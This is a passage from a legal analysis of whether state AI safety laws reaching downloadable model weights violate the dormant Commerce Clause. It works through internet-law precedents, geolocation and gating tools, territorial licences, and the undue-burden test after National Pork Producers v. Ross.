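But Walker distinguished websites from the beer sales in *Healy*. When someone buys beer in Massachusetts, nothing happens in Vermont. A website is available to Vermonters even if none of them visits it, so internet commerce does not quite take place "wholly outside" the state, and Vermont has a stronger interest in it than in the price of beer elsewhere. He still struck down the application of the law, because the internet's reach gave every other state an interest too. A state defending a duty on downloadable weights could argue that it has an interest because its residents can download them, and the developer could respond that every other state has one for the same reason.

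Walker did not apply the undue-burden test, and he limited the order to the plaintiffs' own internet speech instead of blocking the law for everyone. He also predicted that courts would soon treat the internet as a subject that requires a single national rule, but they mostly have not. His own court later upheld a ban on selling certain gift cards within a state because the ban did not directly regulate sales elsewhere. Still, a federal judge in California used his reasoning in 2017 against a state law on posting officials' home addresses, according to Go Syfert's *Am. Booksellers Found. v. Dean*, a record of later citations.

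### The night sky and the credit card

Virginia's law was narrower than the others because it covered only material displayed for commercial purposes, but Spencer still struck it down. He compared the internet to the night sky, where a state cannot hide a constellation from its own citizens without also hiding it from their neighbours. He accepted, however, that technology might some day make the law constitutional.

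Niemeyer thought the technology already existed. Commercial pornography sites routinely asked for a credit card or a personal identification number before showing their main content, and Virginia only wanted them to put the free samples behind the same screen. The trial court had found these measures were not too burdensome for commercial sites, so Niemeyer saw no basis for calling the burden on commerce clearly excessive.

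He had a good point about cost, but these screens sorted visitors by age, not by state, so a website that moved its samples behind a screen would have moved them for visitors nationwide. His argument was therefore that one state's rule may be acceptable even if companies follow it everywhere, as long as it is cheap to follow. Developers facing a modest reporting duty would have to answer that argument even if they could show that their product cannot be kept out of one state.

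The Virginia decision also has less authority than most appeals court decisions. Two of the three judges, including Spencer, were trial judges sitting temporarily on the appeals court. The court's permanent judges then voted four to one to rehear the case, but the vote failed because eight others had disqualified themselves and the court's rules required a majority of all active judges. In *PSINet, Inc. v. Chapman*, Niemeyer (2004) objected to the refusal to rehear the case and called the Commerce Clause ruling "unprecedented". He thought his colleagues had in effect decided that Virginia could not regulate the internet at all.

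### Laws that survived

Courts began to uphold other state internet laws while these cases were still pending. In *State v. Heckel* (2001), the Washington Supreme Court upheld a ban on commercial email with a misleading subject line or a disguised origin. The defendant, an Oregon resident, had sent huge numbers of messages advertising a booklet on how to make money online. The law applied to senders in Washington and to anyone who emailed an address they knew, or had reason to know, belonged to a Washington resident. It did not apply merely because a message passed through the state.

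Unlike the owner of a public website, an email sender chooses who receives the message. Internet providers in Washington had set up a register that senders could use to check whether an address belonged to a resident, so a sender who wanted to treat the state separately could remove those addresses from the list. Geography aside, the court also upheld the law because it required only honesty. Honest email helps commerce, and senders have little legitimate interest in being allowed to deceive residents of the other 49 states.

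A California appeals court reached a similar result in *Ferguson v. Friendfinders* (2002). California required unsolicited commercial email to include a subject-line label and a way to opt out of further messages. The rule covered companies that did business in California and sent such messages to Californians through equipment in the state. A sender could sort its mailing list by state or, if that was too difficult, label every message.

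Website owners gained a similar ability later. In *Greater Los Angeles Agency on Deafness v. CNN* (2014), deaf Californians complained that videos on CNN's website had no captions. CNN argued that a state could not dictate the design of a website used nationwide. The Ninth Circuit rejected the Commerce Clause argument at an early stage of the case because CNN could choose which states' visitors had the option of captions. It could therefore offer them to Californians without changing the website for anyone else. The evidence in *Pataki* indicated that a website owner could not have done this in 1997.

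*Online Merchants Guild v. Cameron* (2021) is the hardest of these cases to explain. Kentucky investigated Amazon sellers who had raised prices early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The sellers argued that Amazon did not let them charge different prices in different states, so Kentucky's limit on price increases would control what they charged everywhere. A trial judge agreed and blocked the investigations, but the Sixth Circuit lifted the order. It reasoned that Kentucky was regulating only sales to Kentuckians, and that any effect on prices elsewhere came from how Amazon had chosen to run its marketplace.

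The sellers could do very little to treat Kentucky separately, but the court found it sufficient that Amazon could have. The decision matters for any supplier that depends on someone else's website, such as a developer that posts weights on a public repository. The developer might argue that *Cameron* does not help a state if the repository also has no practical way to separate users by state.

| Case | State rule | What a publisher or seller could do about one state | Result under the Commerce Clause |
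|---|---|---|---|
| *Pataki* (1997) | New York: no sexual material to minors by computer | Nothing, on the judge's findings | Blocked |
| *Johnson* (1999) | New Mexico: similar | Nothing, on the trial judge's findings | Blocked |
| *Heckel* (2001) | Washington: no deceptive commercial email | Check a register and remove residents from the list | Upheld |
| *Ferguson* (2002) | California: labels and opt-outs for commercial email | Sort the list by state, or label everything | Upheld |
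| *Dean* (2003) | Vermont: no sexual material to known minors online | Very little | Blocked for the plaintiffs' internet speech |
| *PSINet* (2004) | Virginia: no commercial display of sexual material to minors | Screen visitors by age, but not by state | Struck down |
| *CNN* (2014) | California: equal access for deaf people | Offer captions only to Californians | Challenge rejected at an early stage |
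| *Cameron* (2021) | Kentucky: limits on price increases in an emergency | Very little for sellers, but Amazon could allow separate prices | Order against the state lifted |

### The geolocation argument

Two law professors, Jack Goldsmith and Alan Sykes, criticized *Pataki* in 2001. They thought Preska had misunderstood the internet, because companies were already developing ways to identify and filter users by location. They also thought she had misread the law, because states' ordinary rules on fraud and product safety impose costs on outsiders too, and companies that sell nationwide are used to following different rules in different places. In their view, courts should have compared the actual costs and benefits of each law instead of treating effects in other states as a defect. Spencer cited their article in the Virginia case, but only to support a contrast between the internet and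 ordinary bookshops.

Geolocation technology has since weakened this argument. Goldsmith and Volokh (2023), in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, describe how internet companies regularly work out where their users are and change what they show them to target advertisements, detect fraud, charge different prices and comply with local laws. A company that uses geolocation to sell more advertising can hardly claim that it can't use it to comply with state law. Goldsmith and Volokh conclude that courts should not presume that online businesses find it harder than physical ones to adapt to state law. They see support in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), in which the Supreme Court let a state require out-of-state online sellers to collect sales tax, partly because software could help them do it.

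Geolocation is imperfect, and people can disguise where they are. Goldsmith and Volokh therefore assume that the law gives a company a defence if it has made reasonable efforts to keep forbidden content out of the state. Without that defence, a company that blocked most visitors from the state, and so in practice treated it separately, could still be punished for the few who got through. That would push the company to change its product everywhere. Law C, the hypothetical ban on offering untested weights to people in the state, has no such defence, although a developer that tried to block those people could say that it had made them no offer.

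Goldsmith and Volokh also argue that a company's preference for running a single national service should not count against a state law. The Supreme Court took this position in *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), when it let Maryland ban oil producers from running petrol stations. It held that the Commerce Clause does not protect "the particular structure or methods of operation in a retail market". Four justices applied this principle to pork in *Ross*, reasoning that farmers could give all their pigs more room, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. Goldsmith and Volokh argue that an internet company has the same three choices.

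The legal support for this step is weaker than the technical support. On a16z's panel, Paul Mezzina noted that the other five justices seem to have disagreed with the four. Lower courts may still have to follow the four under a rule that gives effect to the narrowest reasoning behind a divided decision, and Goldsmith and Volokh think they should. The argument also assumes that a company has all three choices. Someone whose product cannot be separated by state can only comply everywhere, which is the first choice, or publish nowhere, which is a drastic version of the third.

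*Ross* also affects Preska's comparison with railways. The Supreme Court still treats state laws that obstruct trucks and trains as a special concern. But Goldsmith and Volokh would apply the transport cases only to the internet's cables and technical protocols, not to the content that travels over them. This seems right, because a limit on train length affects everything a railway carries, while a rule about one kind of cargo does not. Model weights are like cargo, so a developer would have trouble winning on the transport cases alone.

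They also doubt that the separate test for inconsistent state rules survives *Ross*, because the majority did not mention it. If they are right, little remains of *Pataki* beyond the undue-burden test, which would require a judge to consider what technology can do now.

### What *Paxton* adds

*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a 2026 Harvard Law Review blog essay, argues that the Supreme Court has removed the factual basis of *Pataki*. The essay relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Court upheld a Texas law requiring certain pornographic websites to verify that their visitors are adults. The Court contrasted today's internet with the "then-nascent" internet of its earlier decisions. According to the essay, modern platforms can comply state by state using geolocation, identity checks and other controls, so burdens that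 looked excessive in 1997 may now be incidental.

*Paxton* supports only part of this. It was a First Amendment case about adults' right to see lawful material, and the Court did not decide whether Texas had burdened interstate commerce. The list of tools for complying state by state comes from the essay, not the opinion. Age and location are also separate facts, as they were in *Pataki*, and a website can confirm that a visitor is 30 years old without learning which state she is in.

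The decision does more to weaken the First Amendment rulings in the New Mexico, Vermont and Virginia cases, which depended on how hard it was to check a reader's age without driving adults away. It only indirectly supports the idea that websites can tell where their visitors are. A website that wants to check only Texans' ages has to know which visitors are in Texas. Pornhub, one of the largest pornography sites, blocked visitors from Texas in 2024 instead of verifying their ages, which suggests that websites can find out.

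The essay's conclusion does not really depend on *Paxton*. Preska based her findings about the internet of 1997 on the evidence the parties gave her, and those findings do not bind a judge who hears different evidence today. Spencer acknowledged this when he allowed that technology might change the result. A company that claims it cannot separate users by state will have to prove it, and the essay's prediction that challenges to AI laws will depend on "concrete evidence of infeasibility or excessive burden" is sound.

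The *Harvard Law Review* essay is less convincing when it applies this argument to AI in general. It observes that AI companies already adapt their products to the laws of different places. That is a fair description of hosted models, but the essay does not discuss models that people download and run themselves. It also assumes that state AI laws do not purport to regulate conduct wholly outside the state, although SB 53 does so if read literally. Finally, it plays down how far *Pataki* went, presenting it as a narrow decision about what publishers could not do, although Preska also declared the whole subject off limits to the states.

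### Geographic separability

Geographic separability best explains the pattern in these cases. It is a supplier's ability to treat users in one state differently, or exclude them, without changing what it does elsewhere. The supplier must know roughly where each user is and be able to act on that knowledge before the user receives the product. An email sender can do this for each address, and a news website can do it for each visit. The publishers in Preska's case could neither tell where their users were nor treat them differently by location.

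Whether a supplier can separate its users by state determines who is responsible for a law's effects in other states. If CNN could caption its videos for Californians alone but decided to caption them for everyone, the wider effect was CNN's choice. A supplier that cannot separate its users has no such choice, and it can use this as evidence of a heavy burden, although that alone does not make a law invalid.

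Other explanations are possible. The laws that judges struck down were all criminal laws that made people afraid to publish material that adults had a right to see, while the laws that survived dealt with deceptive email, captions and prices. Judges may have had more sympathy for an online art gallery than for a spammer. The spam laws also applied only to email with a link to the state, while the New York and New Mexico statutes had no such limit. Still, the judges who struck down laws repeatedly gave as their reason that publishers could not avoid a state, and the Ninth Circuit relied in CNN's case on the fact that CNN could.

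The cases also leave some room for state rules that reach suppliers unable to separate their users. *Heckel* suggests that a rule may survive if following it everywhere barely burdens an honest business, and Niemeyer would have upheld Virginia's law for a similar reason. *Cameron* suggests that a supplier cannot always rely on limits that another company has built into its marketplace. But in most of the cases where courts found that suppliers could separate their users, the supplier handled every delivery itself, unlike a developer of downloadable weights.

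## Whether downloadable weights can be kept out of one state

A developer can use existing tools to avoid supplying its weights to people in one state, but it cannot guarantee that the weights will stay out. It has the most control at the first download and almost none once other people hold copies, so the constitutional argument depends partly on which stage of distribution a state law regulates.

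### Blocking the download

A download request comes from an internet address that usually indicates the user's rough location, so a hosting site can refuse requests from a particular place before it sends anything. Hugging Face has blocked downloads this way in the European Union. When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in 2024, *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* (Durner) recorded a notice on some of the download pages that Meta had "disallowed access to this model in the EU". A repository belonging to CharlieBoyer, a Hugging Face staff member, sets such a block with one line in the file that describes the model.

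That setting covers the EU as a whole, and Hugging Face would need a similar one for Illinois. Adding one is probably not very hard technically, since Pornhub managed to block Texas. A developer could also host the weights on its own website and block Illinois users itself. In *Cameron*, Amazon's failure to offer state-by-state prices did not excuse its sellers. If a court followed that decision, the lack of an Illinois setting on Hugging Face might not help the developer much.

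People can get past location blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a computer somewhere else. The blocks also stop some people they should let through. In the forum post *Gemini API returns "User location is not supported"*, a customer complains that Google's service refused requests from a server in Paris, although Google lists France as a supported country. State borders are probably harder to police than national ones, because people commute across them and companies may route several offices' traffic through one place.

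Mistakes also matter more for weights than for websites, because a single download that gets through leaves a permanent copy in the state. A website that fails to recognise a visitor from Illinois can still block that person later.

### Asking users who they are

A developer can also restrict who can download its weights. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, developers can make people request access, share their username and email address, and answer further questions. A developer could ask which state they live in. Some people are refused access. In the forum thread *Hugging Face Gated Community*, a user reports that Meta's repository rejected a request for a Llama 3.2 model without giving a reason.

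But people can lie on a form, and an email address is weak evidence of where its owner lives. Proof of address would be more reliable but much more intrusive. The developer would have to collect it from Texans and Ohioans too, because it cannot identify the Illinois residents without checking everyone. Because of one state's law, people across the country could no longer download a model anonymously. Even then, proof of address would not show where someone will run the model.

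### Licences that exclude a territory

Developers use licences to control what people do with a model after downloading it, and some have used them to exclude whole regions. In July 2024 Meta said that it would not release its next multimodal model, which could handle text, images, audio and video, in the EU. RightsTech's *Meta won’t release its multimodal Llama AI model in the EU* (2024) quotes a spokesperson who blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

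Meta's Llama 4 terms grant no rights in the multimodal models to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. The exclusion does not apply to end users of products that contain the models. Under Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, an American company may also have developers in its Paris office work with the models and may sell Europeans products built on them.

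So Meta limited who received a licence but did not try to keep the model out of Europe. A similar clause for New York would do little to help a developer avoid the RAISE Act, because the Act covers models "operating" in the state, and a company based in Texas could still run the model in Manhattan.

Tencent (2025), a Chinese technology company, attempted something closer to full exclusion with its Hunyuan Image 3.0 model. Its licence defines the "Territory" as the whole world except the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Users may not run, copy, alter or distribute the model outside the Territory, or display its output there. Anyone who passes the model on within the Territory must include a copy of the agreement.

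Evidence about how well such terms hold is mostly anecdotal. They worry conscientious people, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack is unlikely to be as careful. In the user forum post *Hunyuan License*, Arunderan asked whether someone living in the EU could publish videos made with an earlier Hunyuan model or should "completely keep my hands away".

Both companies have since released major models without these limits. In July, Tencent (2026) published Hy3 for developers worldwide under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* reports that geographical restrictions had hindered adoption of the preview version. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model, under the same licence (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). The exclusions therefore seem to have been business decisions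 that the companies could make and later reverse. But the reversals suggest that excluding a large market disadvantages a developer, even when the model is free.

### Whether a court would enforce the terms

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that many model licences are enforceable. A licence is permission from the owner of a right, usually a copyright. Henderson and Lemley think a court could regard weights as purely functional, more like a procedure than a piece of writing. Copyright would then not protect the weights, and the developer might have nothing to license.

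The developer could argue instead that users had agreed to a contract. But some courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying that copyright law allows. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. If someone in Reno accepts terms that exclude California and then gives the files to a friend in Sacramento, the friend has not agreed to those terms. Tencent tries to solve this by treating any use of its model as acceptance of its terms, but a person who had never seen the terms would have a good argument that they never accepted them.

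When Henderson and Lemley wrote, there had been little enforcement to counter these doubts. They found that developers had suspended some accounts but had never sought damages or an injunction for a breach of their model terms. People had openly used image models to make sexual images of others without consent, which the usual terms prohibit. San Francisco's city attorney, rather than the developers, sued over this.

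A territorial exclusion may still help the developer in court because it is evidence that the developer did not offer its model to people in the state. Law C, the hypothetical ban on offering untested weights there, applies only if the developer made such an offer. California also expects companies to exercise control through licences. Its AI Transparency Act requires providers to revoke a licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has disabled the feature that marks content as AI-generated. The duty begins only when the provider learns of the change, so it does not make the provider responsible for every altered copy.

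### After the first copy

Once someone has a model's files, the developer depends on other people to respect its limits. For example, the cloud company Exoscale lets customers import gated models from Hugging Face. The customer supplies an access code from a user who has permission to read the repository, and Exoscale then runs its own stored copy, which the gate no longer affects. Exoscale could check where its customers are, but the developer has no technical means of making it do so.

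Mirrors are even harder to control. One Hugging Face user keeps a copy of Tencent's Hy3 in 99 parts, many of them larger than seven gigabytes. The model's Apache licence lets anyone redistribute it anywhere. The size of the files slows casual sharing, but Gomes points to programs such as Ollama and LM Studio that run compressed models on ordinary computers, where a cloud company can't monitor their use. He doubts that any single jurisdiction can contain models by restricting access to them.

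A developer that had not permitted copying could ask a website to take down a mirrored copy of the weights. The usual legal tool is a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which requires a copyright that Henderson and Lemley doubt exists. Even a website that cooperates can remove only its own copy.

### The Anthropic shutdown

An episode in June 2026 seems at first to show that access to even hosted models is hard to restrict by user. On Friday 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required the company to disable both models for all customers.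 Amazon's cloud business confirmed that Anthropic had asked it to cut off "all users in all regions" (LBC, 2026).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Other accounts, such as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), rely on the company's own announcement for this point. The explanation is plausible, though, because an internet address can indicate that a user is in Chicago but not that the user is French.

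The episode is weak evidence about sorting users by state because it concerned nationality rather than location. A hosted provider that cannot tell whether a user in Illinois is a foreigner can still usually tell that the user is in Illinois. Two weeks after the first order, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos restriction, and Anthropic restored the model to a group of US organisations. Anthropic could evidently serve a chosen group once it had time and the government had approved the list. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

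The episode shows what can happen when a law depends on a fact that a company does not collect. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. A state could cause a smaller version of this problem by regulating models supplied to its "residents" rather than to people located there. A provider can often detect that a request comes from Nevada, but not that the user is a Californian on holiday. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had updated its privacy policy that month to let it demand a government ID "in certain circumstances", but identity checks would help only partly. A driving licence usually shows an address, which may be out of date, and not a nationality.

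Anthropic could obey the order only because it had not published the weights.

### Files for printing guns

A closer analogy for the Texas developer is Defense Distributed, a Texas company that published files for 3D-printing guns. In 2013 it took down the files for a plastic pistol after the State Department demanded it, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies soon appeared on other websites. A 2018 settlement with the federal government allowed the company to publish again, and several states tried to stop it.

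New Jersey's attorney general, Gurbir Grewal, sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. That November, the state made it a crime to distribute such files, over the internet or otherwise, to anyone in New Jersey who is not a licensed or registered gun manufacturer. California later allowed civil lawsuits against people who knowingly distribute the files to unlicensed people in California. Like Law C, both states' laws apply based on where the recipient is.

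Defense Distributed and a gun-rights group sued in Texas, claiming that the states' actions violated the First and Second Amendments and the dormant Commerce Clause, and that federal export law preempted them. In *Defense Distributed v. Grewal* (2020), the Fifth Circuit let the case against Grewal proceed in Texas, partly because he had demanded that the company stop publishing the files to anyone, not just to New Jersey residents. A second decision in 2022 addressed whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey. Neither decision resolved the Commerce Clause claim, and later argument in New Jersey centred on free speech and gun rights. The two appeals therefore give AI developers little precedent, although the 2020 decision suggests that a Texas company may be able to sue another state's official in Texas.

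In July 2018, after an emergency hearing in Philadelphia, Defense Distributed agreed to block users in Pennsylvania from its website, where it published free files. A publisher could therefore treat one state differently at short notice, without checking identity documents or changing what it offered elsewhere. But the block did not affect copies on other websites, so people in Pennsylvania could still find the files.

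### Perfect exclusion and reasonable efforts

A state could hold a developer to either of two standards. Under a perfect-exclusion standard, the developer is responsible if its model reaches the state by any route. Under a reasonable-efforts standard, it is responsible only if it supplies people there or fails to take sensible steps to avoid doing so.

A developer can limit a state's access to openly released weights but cannot block it completely. If a state required perfect exclusion, the developer would have to follow that state's rules for every open release in the country or stop publishing weights. Unlike an Iowa pig farmer, who can stop selling in California, the developer could not leave the state's market. Developers could cite *Legato Vapors*, the e-cigarette case, against such a requirement.

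If a developer can avoid a state's law by making reasonable efforts to keep its weights out of the state, it can block IP addresses there, refuse access requests from there and exclude the state in its licence. A developer that instead follows the state's rules everywhere has largely chosen to do so. The argument that weights cannot be kept out of a state therefore applies fully only to a law that holds developers responsible for copies they reasonably tried to keep out. Even such a law would not be invalid for that reason alone, since a duty to publish a short report, for example, may cost little to follow nationwide.

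The effect of a law that requires only "reasonable" steps to keep a model out of a state depends on which steps count as reasonable. Developers can easily block the state's IP addresses and add a line to the licence. If the state also expected proof of address and a ban on redistribution, developers could no longer use Apache 2.0 or allow anonymous downloads in any state, which would change how people in the other 49 states obtain models. A developer challenging the law would need to show that the easier steps would not satisfy the state.

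For the five hypothetical laws and two real ones, what matters is whether a Texas developer that blocks the state has escaped the duty:

| | Does a reasonable block end the duty? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Law A: tests before any release, anywhere | No | The duty does not depend on supplying the state |
| Law B: tests by companies that do business in the state | No | A company with other business there is still covered, and one without any never was |
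| Law C: tests before offering weights to people in the state | Probably | The developer has made no offer there, although it has no express defence for leaks |
| Law D: liability for harm in the state | No | A copy used elsewhere can still cause harm there |
| Law E: publication and reporting by companies that do business in the state | No | Same as Law B |
| SB 53 (California) | No, if read literally | The law has no in-state trigger |
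| RAISE Act (New York) | Not clearly | A stranger's copy may be "operating" in New York |

Laws A and B would still impose duties on a developer that kept its model out of the state completely, so they are not perfect-exclusion laws. A developer would do better to challenge them under the extraterritoriality rule. Under Law D, a developer that tested its model properly has a defence even if the model leaks.

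Read literally, New York's RAISE Act could cover a developer that blocked every New York IP address if someone in the state then downloaded the weights from a mirror site. A court that wanted to avoid the constitutional problem could read "operating" to mean operation by the developer or with its cooperation. That reading is awkward because the general scope clause refers only to the model. The legislature could remove the doubt by adding a defence for developers that take reasonable steps to keep a model out of the state.

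The Texas developer has taken no such steps. It can argue that blocking would have been futile, which is true for determined users. But the judge who refused xAI an injunction in March was unreceptive to generalisations, and a developer that has never tried an address block will find it harder to prove that one would not have worked well enough.

### Whether openness is a choice

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that geographic restrictions are "impossible by definition" with open source, because no provider could stop other people from using its model in a particular state. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in companies that state AI laws could affect. They add that a developer might be liable in New York even if it expressly prohibited use there, and that limiting a model to certain states could create problems under consumer protection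 or antitrust law, though they give no example.

The usual definition of open source does not prevent a developer from publishing weights under a licence that excludes a state. It bars licences that discriminate against persons or groups, so a model that excluded Illinois could not be called open source, but its weights could still be published, as Meta and Tencent did when they excluded the EU. A state can also reply that the developer chose the label, the licence and the repository, and so cannot complain that the model crosses state borders when it chose a way of distributing it that ignores them.

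That reply is persuasive when the state asks only for reasonable efforts, because a developer can make those efforts and still publish its weights. It is weaker when the state demands perfect exclusion. A developer can keep real control over where people use a model only by hosting it, and a hosted model is a different product for a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers or a researcher who needs to alter the weights. Perault and Ramaswamy therefore have a point when they deny that openness is merely a "favored" business model, the kind of preference the Supreme Court declined to protect in *Ross*. Their best support is the loss to users who cannot get the same thing from a hosted service. They also cite two presidential administrations' backing of open-source AI, which shows that openness has political support but does not make it any less a choice.

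## The burden on interstate commerce

A developer that cannot keep its weights out of a state may have to follow that state's safety rules for every release in the country. That alone does not make the rules unconstitutional. Under the undue-burden test, the developer must first show that the rules place a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Courts seldom find such a burden when a law treats local and outside companies alike, so a challenge can fail before a judge considers the law's benefits.

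### The cantaloupe case

The test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Bruce Church, a farming company, grew cantaloupes in Arizona and packed them across the border in California. An Arizona official ordered the company to pack them in Arizona, in approved containers, even those it would sell in other states. To comply, the company would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled against the state. As Arnold & Porter summarises the decision, Arizona had only a "tenuous interest" in how the company packed and labelled its fruit, while the burden on goods sold elsewhere was very substantial.

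The Court held that an even-handed law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits", meaning the benefits the state claims. In a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the Court added that how much burden is allowed depends on the kind of local interest and on whether the state could protect that interest with less effect on interstate activity. An AI developer can therefore also argue that a narrower or cheaper duty would protect residents just as well.

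Paul Mezzina, on a16z's panel, described a later case that the state lost. Iowa banned 65-foot trailers, which were standard elsewhere in the Midwest, so trucking companies had to drive around Iowa or move their goods to smaller trucks. The Supreme Court found this very disruptive and did not believe Iowa's claims about safety. Mezzina thinks judges look for "red flags", such as a severe burden or a far-fetched benefit, because they have no exact way to compare a law's burden with its benefit.

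Challengers rarely win under *Pike*. The Sixth Circuit noted in *Truesdell v. Friedlander* (2023) that the Supreme Court had not struck down a law under that test in more than 30 years.

### How the justices divided in *Ross*

The pork producers in *Ross* also lost, although most of the justices were willing to apply the test. The trial court had dismissed their case before anyone presented evidence, so the question was whether their allegations, if true, could amount to an undue burden. They alleged that California's rules would raise production costs by 9.2%, or more than $13 a pig, and cost producers between $290 million and $348 million in total.

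Five justices voted to uphold the dismissal, for different reasons:

| Justices | Did the producers plausibly allege a substantial burden? | Could a court weigh it against this law's benefits? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Uphold the dismissal |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | Uphold the dismissal |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Uphold the dismissal |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send the case back |

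Writing for four justices, Gorsuch reasoned that the law let farmers choose how to respond and harmed only some producers' favoured "methods of operation". Sales might move from farmers who confined their pigs closely to those who did not. In another part of his opinion, which only Thomas and Barrett joined, he argued that judges cannot compare producers' costs with Californians' moral and health interests.

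Chief Justice John Roberts thought the producers had alleged harm to the whole market, not just to particular companies. As the American Bar Association recounts, he relied partly on their claim that the law would force compliance "even by producers who do not wish to sell in the regulated market". The Texas developer would make much the same complaint. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the producers had plausibly alleged heavy costs, mostly outside California, but she did not think a court could weigh those costs against California's interest in keeping inhumane products out of its shops.

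Six justices kept the test, and five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The producers lost because only four justices agreed with them on both points. Perault and Ramaswamy, like Arnold & Porter, attribute to the Court the view of the four justices who thought the alleged burden insufficient, which makes the decision look worse for developers than it was. The four dissenters would have sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the producers had a valid claim. Perault and Ramaswamy incorrectly write that the dissenters would have invalidated California's law.

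If the justices who decided *Ross* heard an AI case, a developer that persuaded Roberts's group would still need one more vote. Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan seem most likely to provide it, because they accept that courts can weigh burdens and benefits of different kinds. They rejected the producers' claim in an opinion that relied on the choices open to farmers, so a developer without those choices could distinguish its case.

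Five justices did agree on one part of Gorsuch's discussion of *Pike*, which said that many cases under the test were really about uncovering discrimination and that the producers' claim fell "well outside *Pike*'s heartland" because they had not alleged any. The Congressional Research Service infers that future challengers will need to allege discrimination before a court weighs burdens and benefits. That seems too strong, because a different majority refused to limit the test to discrimination and interstate transport, as Goldsmith and Volokh note in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*. In *Flynt*, the cardroom case, Bress also placed the claim outside the heartland but still examined the burden. A developer that cannot show discrimination can still sue, but its claim starts out weak.

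### Which reasoning binds other courts

Under *Marks v. United States* (1977), lower courts follow the narrowest reasoning behind a divided decision. In *Ross*, that might be the reasoning of the four justices who found no substantial burden or of the three who thought courts could not do the weighing.

Goldsmith and Volokh think the four-justice opinion is clearly narrower than the three-justice opinion. The four-justice opinion depended on what these producers had alleged and left them free to try again with better allegations, while the three-justice opinion cast doubt on a core part of the test. Justice Brett Kavanaugh also regarded the four-justice view as controlling, although he disagreed with it. Legal Planet (2023), an environmental law blog, found it odd to treat that view as controlling because five justices, including Barrett, had rejected it, and Barrett's vote was needed for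 the result.

In an unpublished June 2024 ruling on a second challenge to California's pork law, the Ninth Circuit disagreed with Goldsmith and Volokh. It concluded that neither explanation for the Supreme Court's result in *Ross* was a logical part of the other, so only the result was binding. It then followed its own 2021 decision in *Ross*, under which higher compliance costs alone are not a significant burden. The ruling is attached to the Iowa Pork Producers Association's *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2024).

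Judge Consuelo Callahan agreed with the outcome but counted the votes of all nine justices, including the dissenters. By her count, a majority thought courts could weigh the pork law's burdens and that the burden alleged was substantial. She would have sent the case back to the trial court if the 2021 decision had not bound her. The association asked the Ninth Circuit to adopt this way of counting and later asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. California's brief in *Iowa Pork Producers v. Bonta* (2025) lists the meaning of the "fractured *Pike* analysis" among the questions presented. The Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

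Producers challenging a nearly identical Massachusetts law also argued that Barrett's vote should be counted with the dissenters'. Judge Gelpí (2025) rejected this argument for the First Circuit in *Triumph Foods, LLC v. Campbell*. He wrote that Barrett had found a burden but still voted against the producers in the earlier case because a court could not compare that burden with the law's benefits. He concluded that the burdens and benefits of the Massachusetts law could not be compared either. The producers asked the Supreme Court for review in March 2026, according to its docket in *Triumph Foods, LLC v. Campbell* (2026).

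Gelpí has the better argument about Barrett, at least in pork cases. Callahan's method combines two majorities made up of different justices, and no majority of the Court would have let the producers' claim continue. But a court that considers itself bound only by the result of *Ross* has more freedom in a case about an AI safety law than in one about pork, unless its own precedents are as strict as the Ninth Circuit's. A challenge to California's SB 53 would come before that circuit.

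However the dispute over *Marks* is resolved, developers must still show a substantial burden before a court weighs it against the law's local benefits. Bress observed that all the opinions in *Ross* require this showing first, and the *Truesdell* court did the same, citing Gorsuch's four-justice opinion.

### The three ways out

Gorsuch saw that pork producers could comply everywhere, supply California separately or leave its market. AI developers have some of the same choices, depending on how they distribute their models. The table assumes that a state requires tests before a model reaches its residents.

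| | Follow the rule everywhere | Treat the state separately | Leave the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a hosted model | Yes | Yes, for safeguards and access, but one set of tests covers the shared model | Yes, by blocking users and giving up customers there |
| Large open-weight developer with customers in the state | Yes | At the first download, but not for later copies | It can give up its business, but its weights may still arrive |
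| The Texas developer | Yes, if it can afford to | At the first download, but not for later copies | It has no business there to give up, and its weights may still arrive |

A provider that hosts a model is in much the same position as the farmers. If Illinois required chatbots to refuse certain questions, the provider could add a filter for users in Illinois. It cannot test a shared model for Illinois alone, but it pays for the tests once and can use the results everywhere.

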